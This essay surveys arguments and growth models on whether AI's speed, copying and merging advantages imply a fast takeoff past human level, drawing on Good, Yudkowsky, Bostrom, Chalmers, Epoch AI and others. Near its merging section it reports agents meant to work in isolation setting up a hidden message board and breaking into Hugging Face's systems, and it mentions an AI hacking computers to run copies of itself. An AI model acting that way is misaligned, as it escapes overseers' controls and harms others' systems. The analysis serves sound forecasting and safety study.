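# Do AI's digital advantages, such as copying, speed and merging, imply a rapid takeoff past human level?

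## The advantages claimed for digital minds, and what takeoff means

A digital mind is a mind that runs as software on a computer. It might be an artificial intelligence (AI) that people designed, or an emulation, which is a working software copy of a particular human brain. Unlike a brain, software can be copied or moved to a faster machine, and some designs allow several copies to combine what they have learned. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than any person at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013), starts from that passage. Writers after Good added the special properties of software to his argument, and some concluded that takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far above human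 level, might last months or less.

That conclusion combines three claims: that digital minds have large advantages over brains, that these advantages make AI progress accelerate, and that the acceleration happens within one AI or one project. The first claim can be true without the second, and the second without the third. A researcher who thinks ten times as fast as a colleague may produce ten times as much every year without ever speeding up further. Acceleration might also spread across the whole economy. Yudkowsky cites a model by the economist Robin Hanson in which computers run emulated workers and the world economy doubles every few months, though no mind in the model is smarter than a human. In 2008, Yudkowsky and Hanson debated "foom", their word for a takeoff both fast and local, and disagreed mainly about whether one project could get far ahead of everyone else.

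### Four groups of advantages

Yudkowsky gave an early list of the advantages in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (drafted in 2002, published in 2007). Kaj Sotala's *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (2012) sorts a longer list into four groups: hardware, self-improvement, co-operation and human handicaps. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) discusses many of the same advantages.

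The hardware advantages are the easiest to quantify. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while computer chips could already execute billions of steps in sequence when Yudkowsky wrote. He did not conclude that an AI would think millions of times as fast as a person. The brain makes up for its slow neurons with some hundred trillion synapses working in parallel, and an AI may have to use much of its serial speed to imitate them. He expected the large gains in simple, routine deliberation, and thought the whole mind could be sped up given enough hardware or optimization. Bostrom adds that signals travel at most 120 metres a second along a nerve fibre, while light can carry them between processors at 300,000 kilometres a second. A machine far larger than a brain could therefore still work as a single unit.

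Hardware can also grow. Yudkowsky estimates that prefrontal capacity increased sixfold over the five million years from *Australopithecus* to modern humans. When he wrote, computing power per dollar was doubling every eighteen months, fast enough to increase sixfold in 3.9 years, and a project with an impressive result might buy or rent hundreds of times more computing power. Sotala qualifies this with Amdahl's law, which gives the speed-up from parallel computing. If a fraction *f* of a program can run in parallel, *n* processors make it 1/((1 − *f*) + *f*/*n*) times as fast. When *f* is 0.9, a thousand processors make the program less than ten times as fast. The extra processors may still help by letting a mind take more things into account at once.

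The self-improvement group of advantages depends on a mind's access to its own code. A digital mind could try out a change on thousands of copies of itself, test them over a long period and delete the ones that got worse. Better algorithms can bring larger gains than better chips. On one production-planning benchmark that Sotala cites, performance rose 43-million-fold between 1988 and 2003, about 1,000-fold from hardware and about 43,000-fold from algorithms. The group also includes motivation, since a tired emulated worker could be replaced with a copy saved after a rest. But Sotala warns that a mind able to rewrite its own motives may end up merely believing that it has achieved its goals.

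Yudkowsky's most distinctive proposal is that an AI could have a sense for code. People see a blue object as blue under yellow or red light because the visual system extracts what stays constant. They have no comparable sense for programs, and Yudkowsky likens the human programmer to a painter with no visual cortex who fills in one pixel at a time. An AI with such a sense might recognize at once that two different-looking pieces of code do the same thing. It might then surpass human programmers before it matched people in general intelligence, which matters for takeoff because programming is the skill used to improve AI.

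Copying comes first among the co-operative advantages. A child takes two or three decades to become a productive worker, but a trained mind can be copied as soon as there is a computer to run the copy. Sotala estimated that even a mind that could get hardware only by hacking other people's computers, and was no better at it than the best malware authors of 2012, could run 12,000 copies of itself once personal computers were a hundred times as powerful. Copies with identical goals would also avoid the free-rider problem, which weakens large human groups because members benefit from the common effort whether or not they contribute.

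Digital minds might also merge, an advantage Yudkowsky calls "agglomerativity". AIs could exchange thoughts, memories and skills in the form in which they store them, until the line between a group and an individual blurred. He argues that people work in teams because nobody can build a bigger human, and that although six humans have a fair advantage over one human, one human has an enormous advantage over six chimpanzees. Bostrom imagines a billion copies of a program pooling their databases every hour so that each knows what any of them has learned. He excludes the first emulations, because they would lack a common format for memories. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton later made a similar argument about neural networks that share weights.

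Sotala's list of human handicaps includes mental shortcuts, a tendency to treat every other mind as if it were human, and beliefs held because they are socially useful. For example, people asked how much a company will grow in five years tend to answer the easier question of how fast it has grown so far. An AI has an advantage here only if its own reasoning is free of such faults. Running on a computer does not guarantee that, and an AI that learned from human writing could well acquire them.

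Both Yudkowsky and Sotala say it is uncertain how many of these advantages a real system would have. Ordinary programs do not get bored or lose their place in a long calculation, but Yudkowsky warns that these strengths need not carry over to real AI. He compares an AI's relation to its program with a person's relation to a cell. The complexity that matters is at a much higher level, and the properties of the parts may not carry over to it. For Sotala, the advantages depend partly on how fast hardware grows and how much of it already exists when the right software arrives. If hardware has advanced faster than software, the first digital minds will have ample computing power available from the start, a situation he calls a hardware overhang. The advantages also depend on how easily minds can be modified. If intelligence turns out to be a collection of special tricks with no compact theory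 behind it, improving a mind may be slow.

Copying a digital mind requires only enough hardware, while new mental modules, shared skills and perfect co-operation all require minds that someone can take apart and change. Today's neural networks are easy to copy, because anyone who has a network's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, can duplicate it exactly. They are much harder to modify in this way, because researchers only partly understand how the weights produce the network's behaviour, although further training can change the weights without that understanding.

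### Takeoff and its speed

Bostrom says takeoff starts when a machine roughly matches a typical adult who has the usual information sources and technical aids. It ends when the machine reaches "strong superintelligence", a level vastly beyond the combined intellect of present-day humanity. He calls a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes, hours or days. Other authors define these terms differently, and even a "slow" takeoff can be dramatic. An AI safety textbook from CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, suggests that a slow takeoff might bring economic growth of 10 to 30 per cent a year before growth accelerates further.

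The phrase "hard takeoff" often means more than rapid improvement. Sotala uses it for a scenario in which an AI improves quickly and becomes the dominant power before people have time to react. He considered this a real possibility and thought it sensible to plan for, because it leaves the least time to prepare. But he suspected that it had drawn a disproportionate share of attention, and he thought that development over years or decades was dangerous too. Digital minds might stay fairly weak for years and then benefit from a sudden breakthrough in hardware or software, or they might hold one another in check until something upset the balance.

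Bostrom distinguishes three ways a system could be far above human level. Speed superintelligence does what a human intellect does, only much faster. In his example, an emulation sped up a millionfold would complete a millennium of intellectual work in one working day. Collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds whose joint performance far exceeds that of any present group. Quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter, as humans are smarter than chimpanzees or dolphins. The forms suit different tasks. Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 5*, a post for an online reading group on the book, illustrates this with a search for a single fact on the internet. Someone running at ten times normal speed finds it ten times sooner, while ten people searching side by side find it only a little sooner.

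Faster chips lead directly to speed superintelligence and copying leads to collective superintelligence, but neither leads as clearly to quality superintelligence. Bostrom doubts that an office full of hack writers could write a novel equal to Proust's, and he suspects that some scientific problems are similar. But he argues that each form of superintelligence could eventually develop the technology to create the others, and that a tightly integrated collective might become a single smarter mind. So speed and copying mostly have to produce smarter AI through research, and the pace of takeoff depends on how much they speed up that research.

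### From advantage to acceleration

In a 2013 commentary for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, the philosopher John Danaher observed that an intelligence explosion requires advantages that feed back into making more intelligent machines, so a catalogue like Sotala's does not settle the question. This feedback is usually called recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI and the improved AI is better at making the next improvement.

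Yudkowsky distinguishes this loop from earlier forms of progress. When evolution shaped the hominid line and human brains later built up culture, gains made further gains easier, but the thing doing the improving stayed roughly the same. He calls such processes weakly self-improving. In a strongly self-improving process, the gains also make the improver more intelligent. Strong self-improvement can still be slow, and he expected human programmers to do almost all of the work in the early stages, while the AI was a poor designer. Continued progress depends on whether each improvement reveals enough new ones to reach the next step. He wrote that he had no idea where open-ended improvement would begin or how fast progress would be beyond that point.

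He nonetheless saw "no current grounds" for expecting AI to remain in the human range for long, because it would be too great a coincidence if every route to further progress closed at exactly the level of the first species able to build computers. This is a persuasive argument against a ceiling at human level. It is much weaker evidence about how long AI would stay in the human range, since an AI that improved at a steady, modest rate for thirty years would not stop at human level either.

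Bostrom puts the question of duration into a formula:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effective effort put into improving the system, and recalcitrance is the system's resistance to improvement. Suppose a system must climb from 100 to 1,000 points on a capability scale, and a human team adds 10 points a year. In the last three rows of the table below, the AI improves itself. It starts with as much effort as the digital team, and its effort grows in proportion to its capability.

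| Source of effort | Difficulty | Years from 100 to 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Human team | Constant | 90 |
| Digital team with ten times the effort | Constant | 9 |
| The AI itself | Constant | 2.3 |
| The AI itself | Grows in proportion to capability | 9 |
| The AI itself | Grows with the square of capability | 49.5 |

The digital team's tenfold advantage cuts the wait to a tenth, but a fixed advantage raises the rate only once, so the team gains 100 points in the first year and 100 in the last. When the AI works on itself and difficulty stays constant, progress accelerates. When difficulty rises in step with capability, the AI keeps getting better at improving itself, yet it gains no more per year at the end than at the start. In the last row, it slows down as it gets smarter, and by 1,000 points it adds only 10 points a year, the same as the human team. Progress accelerates only if effort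 grows faster than difficulty, and a list of advantages alone can't establish that it does.

Bostrom expects the effort going into a promising system to rise, first because the system attracts money and researchers, and later because it contributes its own work. He calls the point at which the system supplies most of the effort the crossover. In his worked example, constant outside effort doubles the system's capability every 18 months, which implies that recalcitrance, the difficulty of improving the system, falls as capability rises. At the crossover the AI's own effort matches the outside effort, so the total has doubled. Capability then doubles in 7.5 months and grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months. Much of this acceleration depends on recalcitrance falling. If recalcitrance is constant and the AI does all the work, the same formula gives ordinary exponential growth, with a fixed doubling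 time. Bostrom offers both cases as illustrations. He concludes that a fast or moderate takeoff looks more likely, but that a slow one remains possible.

His case for low recalcitrance relies heavily on overhangs, which are resources already available when AI reaches human level. A project might buy many times more computers, or a system that had just learned to read with understanding might master the Library of Congress within weeks. Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 6*, set out the argument step by step and did not think it held. Her reconstruction depends on the premise that recalcitrance will not grow much between the crossover and superintelligence. Participants in the discussion added that overhangs are one-off gains, and that developers would probably have used them up before AI reached human level. Large language models support this point about reading material, since they acquire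 their abilities by training on much of the public internet.

A large enough one-off gain can still produce a rapid takeoff. If the digital team in the table had a thousand times the human team's effort, and this sped up every part of the work, it would finish in 33 days at a constant rate of progress.

Without a gain that large, whether takeoff is rapid depends on the strength of the feedback, which Yudkowsky's 2013 paper treats as an open problem. Grace uses Google to show how weak the feedback can be. If Google makes its search engine 10 per cent faster, its own staff, who also use the engine, can make the next improvement sooner. But if they spend about half a per cent of their working time on searches, the faster engine saves them 0.05 per cent of their working time, and the next improvement arrives only 1.0005 times as fast.

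## What speed, copying and merging each add to research

### Speed

Google's staff use the search engine they improve, but they don't run on it. If they were programs running on computers they designed, each faster computer would speed up all of their thinking, and the feedback would be much stronger. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Sustained Strong Recursion*, illustrated this difference with Intel's chip engineers. Computing power then doubled about every eighteen months. He guessed that giving the engineers computers from ten years in the future might shorten the next doubling to seventeen months. But if the engineers themselves ran as software, moving them to chips six doublings ahead would make them work 64 times as fast.

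Good's 1965 argument doesn't specify how long each generation of machines would take to design the next. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge claimed that more intelligent entities would create still more intelligent ones "on a still-shorter time scale". He drew an analogy with evolution. People solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does because they can try things out in their heads, and he expected machines that ran such trials much faster to bring another change of that size.

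The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, separates Good's intelligence explosion from a "speed explosion", which he traces to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*. Either could happen without the other. Chalmers quotes a short version of the speed argument that Yudkowsky wrote in 1996. Suppose that computing speed doubles after every two years of research, as the researchers experience time. Once the researchers are software, the first doubling takes two calendar years. They now think twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third takes six months, and so on:

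2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + ... = 4 years

The total never passes four years, however many doublings it includes, so speed would increase without limit within four years. Chalmers adds that if each generation were also 10 per cent more intelligent than the last, intelligence would increase without limit by the same date. He does not expect literal infinities, because physics forbids them, but he thinks human brains are unlikely to be near the physical limits. The argument therefore still suggests machines far beyond human brains in a fairly short time. In his formal version he allows decades for each step past human level, though he thinks years would be a reasonable guess.

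The series converges only because it includes no delays other than thinking time. Making the chips also takes time. Suppose it adds six months to each generation, however fast the designers think.

| Speed, as a multiple of human speed | Years, if only thinking takes time | Years, with six months of chip building per generation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 |
| 8 | 3.5 | 5 |
| 16 | 3.75 | 5.75 |
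| 1,024 | just under 4 | 9 |
| about 1 million | just under 4 | 14 |

After the first few generations, manufacturing takes up nearly all of the time, and speed doubles about every six months. That is still a thousandfold gain every five years, but the doubling time no longer shrinks. The delay holds back intelligence more, because it gains only 10 per cent per generation. After ten generations, which take nine years, it has risen by a factor of 2.6.

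Yudkowsky's 2008 essay removes this delay by assumption. He lets *y* stand for the time that the software researchers have experienced and sets their speed at *e*^*y*, which gives

d*y*/d*t* = *e*^*y*, with the solution *y* = −ln(*C* − *t*)

where *t* is calendar time and *C* is the date at which *y* becomes infinite. The equation describes a world in which the whole economy runs on the chips it produces, and in which robots and sensors speed up along with the researchers. In that world even a long technical stall passes quickly. If chips stopped improving for ten subjective years while everyone ran at 64 times human speed, the stall would last about eight weeks by the calendar. Yudkowsky called the scenario unrealistic, and noted that if sensors and manipulators were the limiting resource, their rate of progress would have to go into the equation instead. Hanson replied that the model was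 "extremely stark" and omitted the usual elements of even the simplest growth models.

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, concentrate on software partly because an improved AI system can return to research almost at once, while new hardware depends on manufacturing and construction cycles that last years. But developers still have to train new models, and the longest training runs take three months or more. If every doubling required a new three-month run, speed could rise at most sixteenfold a year. Developers might avoid some of the wait by repeatedly improving an existing model or by finding more efficient training methods, but Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far these workarounds can go.

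Speed alone does not produce what Bostrom calls quality superintelligence. Vinge doubted that a dog's mind, run fast enough to live a thousand years, would arrive at any human insight. So speed brings forward the discoveries that researchers of a given ability would have made anyway. It does this better than adding researchers, as in Grace's example of the internet search. Yudkowsky points out that ten thousand researchers cannot do in one year what a hundred can do in a hundred years, because some of the work depends on earlier results.

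### Copying

Solomonoff's own equations count researchers, and nobody in them thinks any faster. About ten years after the first machine with human-level ability in science, he expected there to be ten thousand duplicates, enough to match the world's computer scientists. The model then runs as follows, where *c* is the size of the research community (1 at the start), *x* is the computing power a dollar buys, *R* is spending on AI researchers, and *A* is a constant:

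d*c*/d*t* = *R* *x*

d(ln *x*)/d*t* = *A* *c*

In the first equation, money buys more artificial researchers as computing gets cheaper. In the second, computing gets cheaper faster when there are more researchers. Together, the equations make *c* reach infinity at a finite date that depends on the budget. The wait is about eleven years if a year's spending at the starting price buys a tenth as many researchers as the human community contains, and under five if it buys as many as the whole community. Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that the equations break down, and predicted growth of at least a hundredfold over the eleven years.

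Forty years later it is possible to estimate how many copies one company could run. Language models work in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so Chan and colleagues divide the tokens OpenAI could generate in a day by the tokens a model uses to do a day of a researcher's work:

10^13 tokens a day ÷ (5 × 10^5 tokens per researcher-day) = 2 × 10^7 researchers

The top figure is a rough estimate of OpenAI's inference compute, the computing power it has for running trained models. The bottom figure comes from a benchmark of AI research tasks, on which models produced an average of half a million tokens in runs of up to eight hours. Allowing for a roughly tenfold error in either direction, the workforce would be between 2 million and 200 million. By comparison, leading AI companies employ thousands of researchers.

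The method comes from Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (2025), which estimated about 7 million, with a range from 400,000 to 300 million. The estimate depends heavily on how tokens are converted into work. Epoch AI put OpenAI's output at 19 trillion tokens a day. A person thinking at 380 words a minute would produce about 240,000 tokens in a working day, which implies 80 million digital workers. A conversion based on the number of tokens GPT-5 used on software tasks gives between 2.4 and 24 million. A cruder method, dividing OpenAI's computing power by an estimate of the human brain's, gives about 100,000.

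These figures measure capacity, and OpenAI could not put all of its inference compute into research without cutting off its customers. The output of 20 million researchers could also come from 200,000 copies running at a hundred times human speed, if the hardware allowed it, and the faster copies would be better at work that has to be done in order. Epoch AI counts workers only for tasks that AI can already do, and an extra million copies do not help with a task that none of them can perform. OpenAI's use of agents is far below its capacity. According to Zach Mink of the newsletter The Rundown AI, the company reported in September 2026 that its coding agents ran for 3.1 workdays for every human workday across its research operation.

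Chan and colleagues' estimate also assumes that an expert-level AI would cost about as much to run as today's systems. Copying a file of weights costs almost nothing, but every copy needs chips and electricity while it works, and the first expert-level AI might need a lot of both. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord looked for evidence of this in data from METR, which measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete. He divided the cost of a task by the hours a human would need for it, and compared the result with a software engineer's $120 an hour. At their cheapest, the agents cost between 40 cents and $40 an hour, but they cost much more near the limit of their abilities. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, and OpenAI's o3 reached $350 an hour.

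These figures are probably too high. Ord suspected that the prices for OpenAI's models were overestimates. His method also takes a budget big enough for the longest tasks a model completes and divides it by the length of a shorter task. Costs also fall over time. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls roughly five- to tenfold a year, though benchmarks may exaggerate the trend. A score of about 27 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, took 43 million tokens in April 2025 and 5 million that December, at about a third of the cost.

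Suppose the first expert-level AI costs a hundred times as much per day of work as Chan and colleagues assume. OpenAI's chips could still run the equivalent of 200,000 researchers, many times the staff of any AI company. If costs fell at the fastest rate in Epoch AI's range, the extra cost would disappear in two years. High running costs are therefore unlikely to keep the AI workforce small for long, but they could easily delay its growth by a year or two, which is a long time for a takeoff that is supposed to last months.

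A workforce made of software can also keep growing faster than any human population could. The researcher Carl Shulman made this case in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, arguing that AI labour grows with chip supply and software efficiency, both of which have been growing fast. OpenAI's spending on computing power rose from $6 billion to $13 billion in the year to mid-2025, according to Epoch AI. Chan and colleagues calculate that, once AI does all the research, efficiency gains at their current pace would enlarge the workforce a hundredfold within months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

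Holden Karnofsky's *The Duplicator* explains why such growth might reinforce itself. He imagines a machine that instantly copies any person. For most of history, he argues, more people had more ideas, the ideas raised output, and the output fed more people, so growth accelerated. Then richer families began to have fewer children, so extra output no longer led to more people, and growth settled at a roughly constant rate. Copying would let output produce more people again. In his toy economy, 100 people produce 100 units a year, every ten units buy one more copy, and new ideas raise productivity by 5 per cent. Growth is undramatic at first, but the numbers eventually become too large for his spreadsheet. He suggests that the world economy, which now takes decades to double, might double every year or even every month with a duplicator.

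Karnofsky acknowledges that economists disagree about whether past growth followed this pattern, and that the loop accelerates only if the population grows faster than new ideas become harder to find. His argument also concerns the whole economy, where Epoch AI's 7 million extra workers would make little difference because the world's workforce is hundreds of times larger. But the leading AI companies together have only about 10,000 employees, so the same workers could transform AI research if their owner assigned them all to it.

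How much a research team gains from a thousand extra copies depends on how well they can divide the work and combine the results. Phil Trammell examines this constraint in a July 2026 report listed on Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* page. In Cold Takes' *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal*, Karnofsky extends Sotala's idea of testing changes on copies to research problems. Hundreds of temporary copies try different approaches, and only the most successful one is copied again. The others' experience is lost unless there is some way to combine what they learned.

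### Merging

*Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, by Hinton, argues that digital networks can share what they learn directly, which brains cannot do. A digital network's weights work equally well on any suitable computer, so thousands of identical copies can run at once, each studying different data. Each copy calculates how its weights should change based on its data. The copies then average these changes and all apply the result, so every copy benefits from data that only one of them has studied. In a brain, or in a machine that exploits the quirks of its own circuits, the learned connections are useless to any other device. A student therefore has to learn by imitating what the teacher says and does, which Hinton calls "a slow and painful process".

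A network with 100 billion weights can pass on 100 billion numbers in one round of averaging, while a person speaking 150 words a minute without a break would need more than a thousand years to say that many words. Most of those numbers carry very little information, so the comparison exaggerates the difference, but even a small fraction of them would be far more than a conversation can convey. Solomonoff made a similar point about speech in 1985 and concluded that a single machine with *n* times the capacity would do much more than *n* times as much science.

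Developers already use merging to train large models. They spread the data over thousands of chips and combine the resulting weight changes, and Hinton says this is why chatbots such as GPT-4 can learn thousands of times more than any one person. But GPT-4 learned from far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime and was still a weaker researcher than many people who had read much less, which limits what his argument can show about takeoff. Merging explains how AI acquires knowledge so quickly once the data exist, but in research somebody has to produce the data first, by running experiments or finding proofs.

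Averaging also requires copies that are nearly identical. Two networks trained separately may store the same skill in different weights, so their average can perform worse than either network. Frequent merging can keep copies similar enough for averaging to work, but copies that have spent months on separate projects may have diverged too far, even though they have the most new knowledge to combine.

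Most models today do not learn this way while they work. A commercial language model usually keeps the same weights from one task to the next. It can make notes and read them later, but a lesson from one job enters the weights of other copies only if the developer uses it in further training. Epoch AI raises the possibility that AI could pick up missing skills very quickly in the future if millions of digital workers learned from their work and shared the results.

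The closest thing to merging in current practice is training in which a model makes many attempts at a problem and learns from the ones that succeed. Chan and colleagues note that this works well in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer immediately. It should also suit much of AI research, since agents can test a change and measure the effect. Feedback in biology is slower, more expensive and less reliable, and pooling the experience of many copies would not make cells grow faster in an experiment.

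Without shared weights, copies have to communicate through language. Chan and colleagues describe an incident in which OpenAI gave cybersecurity tests to about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation. The agents set up a makeshift message board, used it to co-ordinate, and broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. Large groups of AI agents can evidently organise themselves, but these agents did it by writing messages, much as people would.

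Two writers have described how copying and merging might change whole organisations. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), Shulman argued that competition would favour groups of emulations that were copies of one another and willing to sacrifice themselves for the group. Such a group would need little effort to guard against disloyalty. Patel's essay *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025) applies similar ideas to companies. A firm could copy its best employee, along with everything that employee had learned on the job. A central AI could send copies of itself into every department and absorb what they found out. The firm could also distil its most capable minds by training smaller, cheaper models to imitate them.

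Such a firm would have fewer quarrels than a human one, but its members would also tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose a reviewer misses a certain kind of error one time in ten. Three reviewers whose mistakes are independent will all miss it only one time in a thousand, while three copies that fail in the same cases will all miss it one time in ten, just as a single reviewer would. A firm can reduce this problem by giving its copies different training and experience, but the more their weights differ, the harder they become to merge.

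## Whether the gains compound: ideas, compute and experiments

A company with millions of AI researchers might make several years of progress quickly and then slow down, because the easiest discoveries tend to come first. Economists have a standard equation for this problem in human research, and people who model takeoff have borrowed it. Chan and colleagues write it as

d*A*/d*t* = *A*^(1 − *β*) *E*^*λ*

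Here *A* is software quality, which doubles when developers can reach the same ability with half the computing power. *E* is the amount of research labour. The exponent *λ* describes how much the pace of progress rises with extra labour. When *λ* is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the pace. When it is lower, the pace rises by less because some researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent *β* describes how quickly new ideas become harder to find.

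Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate of software quality, *A*^(−*β*) *E*^*λ*. With a fixed human staff and a positive *β*, this rate falls as *A* rises. Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers, so *E* = *kA*, where *k* is a constant, and

growth rate = *k*^*λ* *A*^(*λ* − *β*)

The rate increases with *A* only if *λ* is greater than *β*. Researchers usually express this as a ratio, *r* = *λ*/*β*, called the returns to research effort, which is the number of times software quality doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If *r* is above 1, there is a software intelligence explosion, in which AI progress keeps accelerating through better software alone. If *r* is below 1, AI still improves itself, but more and more slowly.

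In their worked example, Chan and colleagues set *λ* at 1.40 and *β* at 1.01. Each doubling of *A* then multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or 1.31, so the next doubling takes 76 per cent as long. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, roughly the current pace of improvement from software. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress is more than ten times as fast as today. The table below keeps *β* at 1.01 and varies *r*.

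| *r* | Length of the ninth doubling | Time for all nine doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 14 months | 76 months |
| 1 | 4.5 months | 41 months |
| 1.2 | 1.5 months | 25 months |
| 1.39 (the worked example) | 2 weeks | 17 months |
| 1.9 | 1 day | 10 months |

Every row starts at today's pace, so the table leaves out any jump when millions of AI researchers first start work. But the last row is hard to believe, because a company that has to train new models could hardly double its software quality in a day. The speed also depends on more than *r*. Halving both exponents in the worked example leaves *r* unchanged but raises the time to reach ten times today's pace from 17 months to 32.

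The exponents come from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025). Ho and Whitfill don't put much trust in them. A *λ* above 1 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of progress, which they call unrealistic. They hope the ratio, *r*, is more reliable than either exponent. Their central estimates of *r* lie between 1.2 and 1.9, but the 90 per cent intervals are wide: 0.73 to 2.09 for computer vision, 0.38 to 2.71 for reinforcement learning, and 1.07 to 3.21 for language models.

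To get these figures, Ho and Whitfill compared the growth in published papers with the average rate of software progress. Papers are a poor measure of effort. For example, a count of language papers misses some of the work behind "residual connections", which language models use but which came largely from computer vision. Ho and Whitfill also repeated the estimate with OpenAI's own inputs. In continuous annual growth rates, its spending on computing power grew at 1.3 and its staff at 0.85, while software improved at 1.1. If computing power accounts for two thirds of research input, total input grew at about 1.15, which puts *r* at 0.96, just below the threshold.

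*r* cannot stay above 1 forever, because software eventually approaches physical limits. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* estimates that 6 to 16 factors of ten of improvement would remain after full automation. The nine doublings in the table would use fewer than three of them.

### Dividing the work

In the growth equation, enough researchers can make progress arbitrarily fast. Even with *λ* at 0.5, a million times as many researchers would make progress a thousand times as fast. Under Amdahl's law, which Sotala applied to the workings of a single mind, steps that must follow one another limit the speedup. If such steps make up 1 per cent of a project, a thousand researchers finish it 91 times as fast as one would, and a million finish it only 100 times as fast.

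Amdahl's law assumes that a fixed share of the work must be done in sequence, but better tools can reduce that share. Trammell (2026) adds such tools to the growth model in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. In his example, a robot factory can't double its productivity in ten minutes, however many engineers it hires, because improvements need several rounds of design and testing. An accurate simulator of the production line would let the engineers run many of those tests at once. The available tools therefore limit how much research effort is useful at any given time.

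Progress after automation depends on how quickly this ceiling rises. If it rises at least as fast as research effort, the usual condition on *r* still determines whether an explosion occurs. If it rises more slowly than effort but faster than the technology improves, an explosion still occurs, but more slowly. If it rises just fast enough for ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without making it increase indefinitely.

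Trammell expects AI researchers to start with a large advantage, since new copies can share code and experiment logs without years of training. But he thinks today's copies are too similar, and suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than an Einstein and a Bohr. Almost nobody has studied how fast the number of agents that can usefully work on one problem rises. He proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents a fixed time to work on the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, to see when extra agents stop helping.

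### Running the experiments

AI researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily research labour can replace that computing power. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) show how the condition for an intelligence explosion depends on this elasticity when the stock of chips is fixed.

| Elasticity | Effect of adding labour alone | Condition for an explosion |
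|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | Labour can replace experiments | *λ* > *β* |
| Exactly 1 | Labour always helps, but less | (1 − *γ*)*λ* > *β*, where *γ* is the weight of compute in research |
| Below 1 | Experiments eventually limit progress | *β* < 0 |

The condition in the last row means that ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider this implausible, because progress would then explode even with a fixed human staff. Even the condition in the middle row is hard to meet. Ho and Whitfill put the weight of compute at about two thirds, which cuts their central estimate for language models from 1.89 to 0.63.

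To estimate the elasticity, Whitfill and Wu collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over this period, and the companies shifted heavily towards it. In a simple model this gives an elasticity of 2.58, so computing power and researchers are good substitutes and an explosion is possible.

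Their second model counts experiments nearly as large as the largest training runs. Each calculation got cheaper, but those runs grew so quickly that the cost of one such experiment rose faster than wages. The companies still spent a growing share of their money on computing power, as one would expect if researchers were of little use without large experiments. The estimated elasticity is −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which adding researchers without adding experiments achieves nothing.

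The same data therefore support opposite conclusions, depending on whether experiments have to grow along with the largest models. One weakness of the second estimate is that Whitfill and Wu relied on a single report, that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company and year. This in effect assumes that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed. But the first model has a problem too, because adding the size of training runs should not have changed its result if it were correct.

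One reply to the pessimistic model is that researchers can learn a lot from small experiments. If a test at a thousandth of full size predicts the full-size result, a company can run a thousand tests with the compute needed for one full-size test. Whitfill and Wu point out that this multiplies the number of experiments only once. For an explosion to continue, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at extrapolating from ever smaller tests. Chan and colleagues think more research could plausibly improve extrapolation, and note that researchers can already extrapolate from very small scales.

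Experiments may also come to need less computing power. Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* argues that better algorithms have made experiments and training runs more efficient, and could continue to. In Whitfill and Wu's second model this doesn't help, because the largest training runs benefit equally, so the ratio between the two stays the same. A company could avoid this by using less computing power to train each new model and more for experiments, but each new model would then gain less in ability.

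Some evidence suggests that gains in training efficiency depend heavily on scale. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites work by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who traced a 6,930-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Changes that help more at larger scale account for a factor of 2,700, and everything else for a factor of only about 2.6. A company with a fixed stock of chips would keep the benefit of those changes, but it might find fewer new ones of the same kind.

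A bottleneck that rules out an explosion can still allow a large acceleration. Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* considers an elasticity of about 0.83, at which unlimited AI labour would make software progress about 30 times as fast. With an elasticity of 0.5 and equal weight on labour and compute, the same formula allows only a doubling. The predicted acceleration is therefore very sensitive to the elasticity, which nobody has measured well.

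### More researchers or better ones

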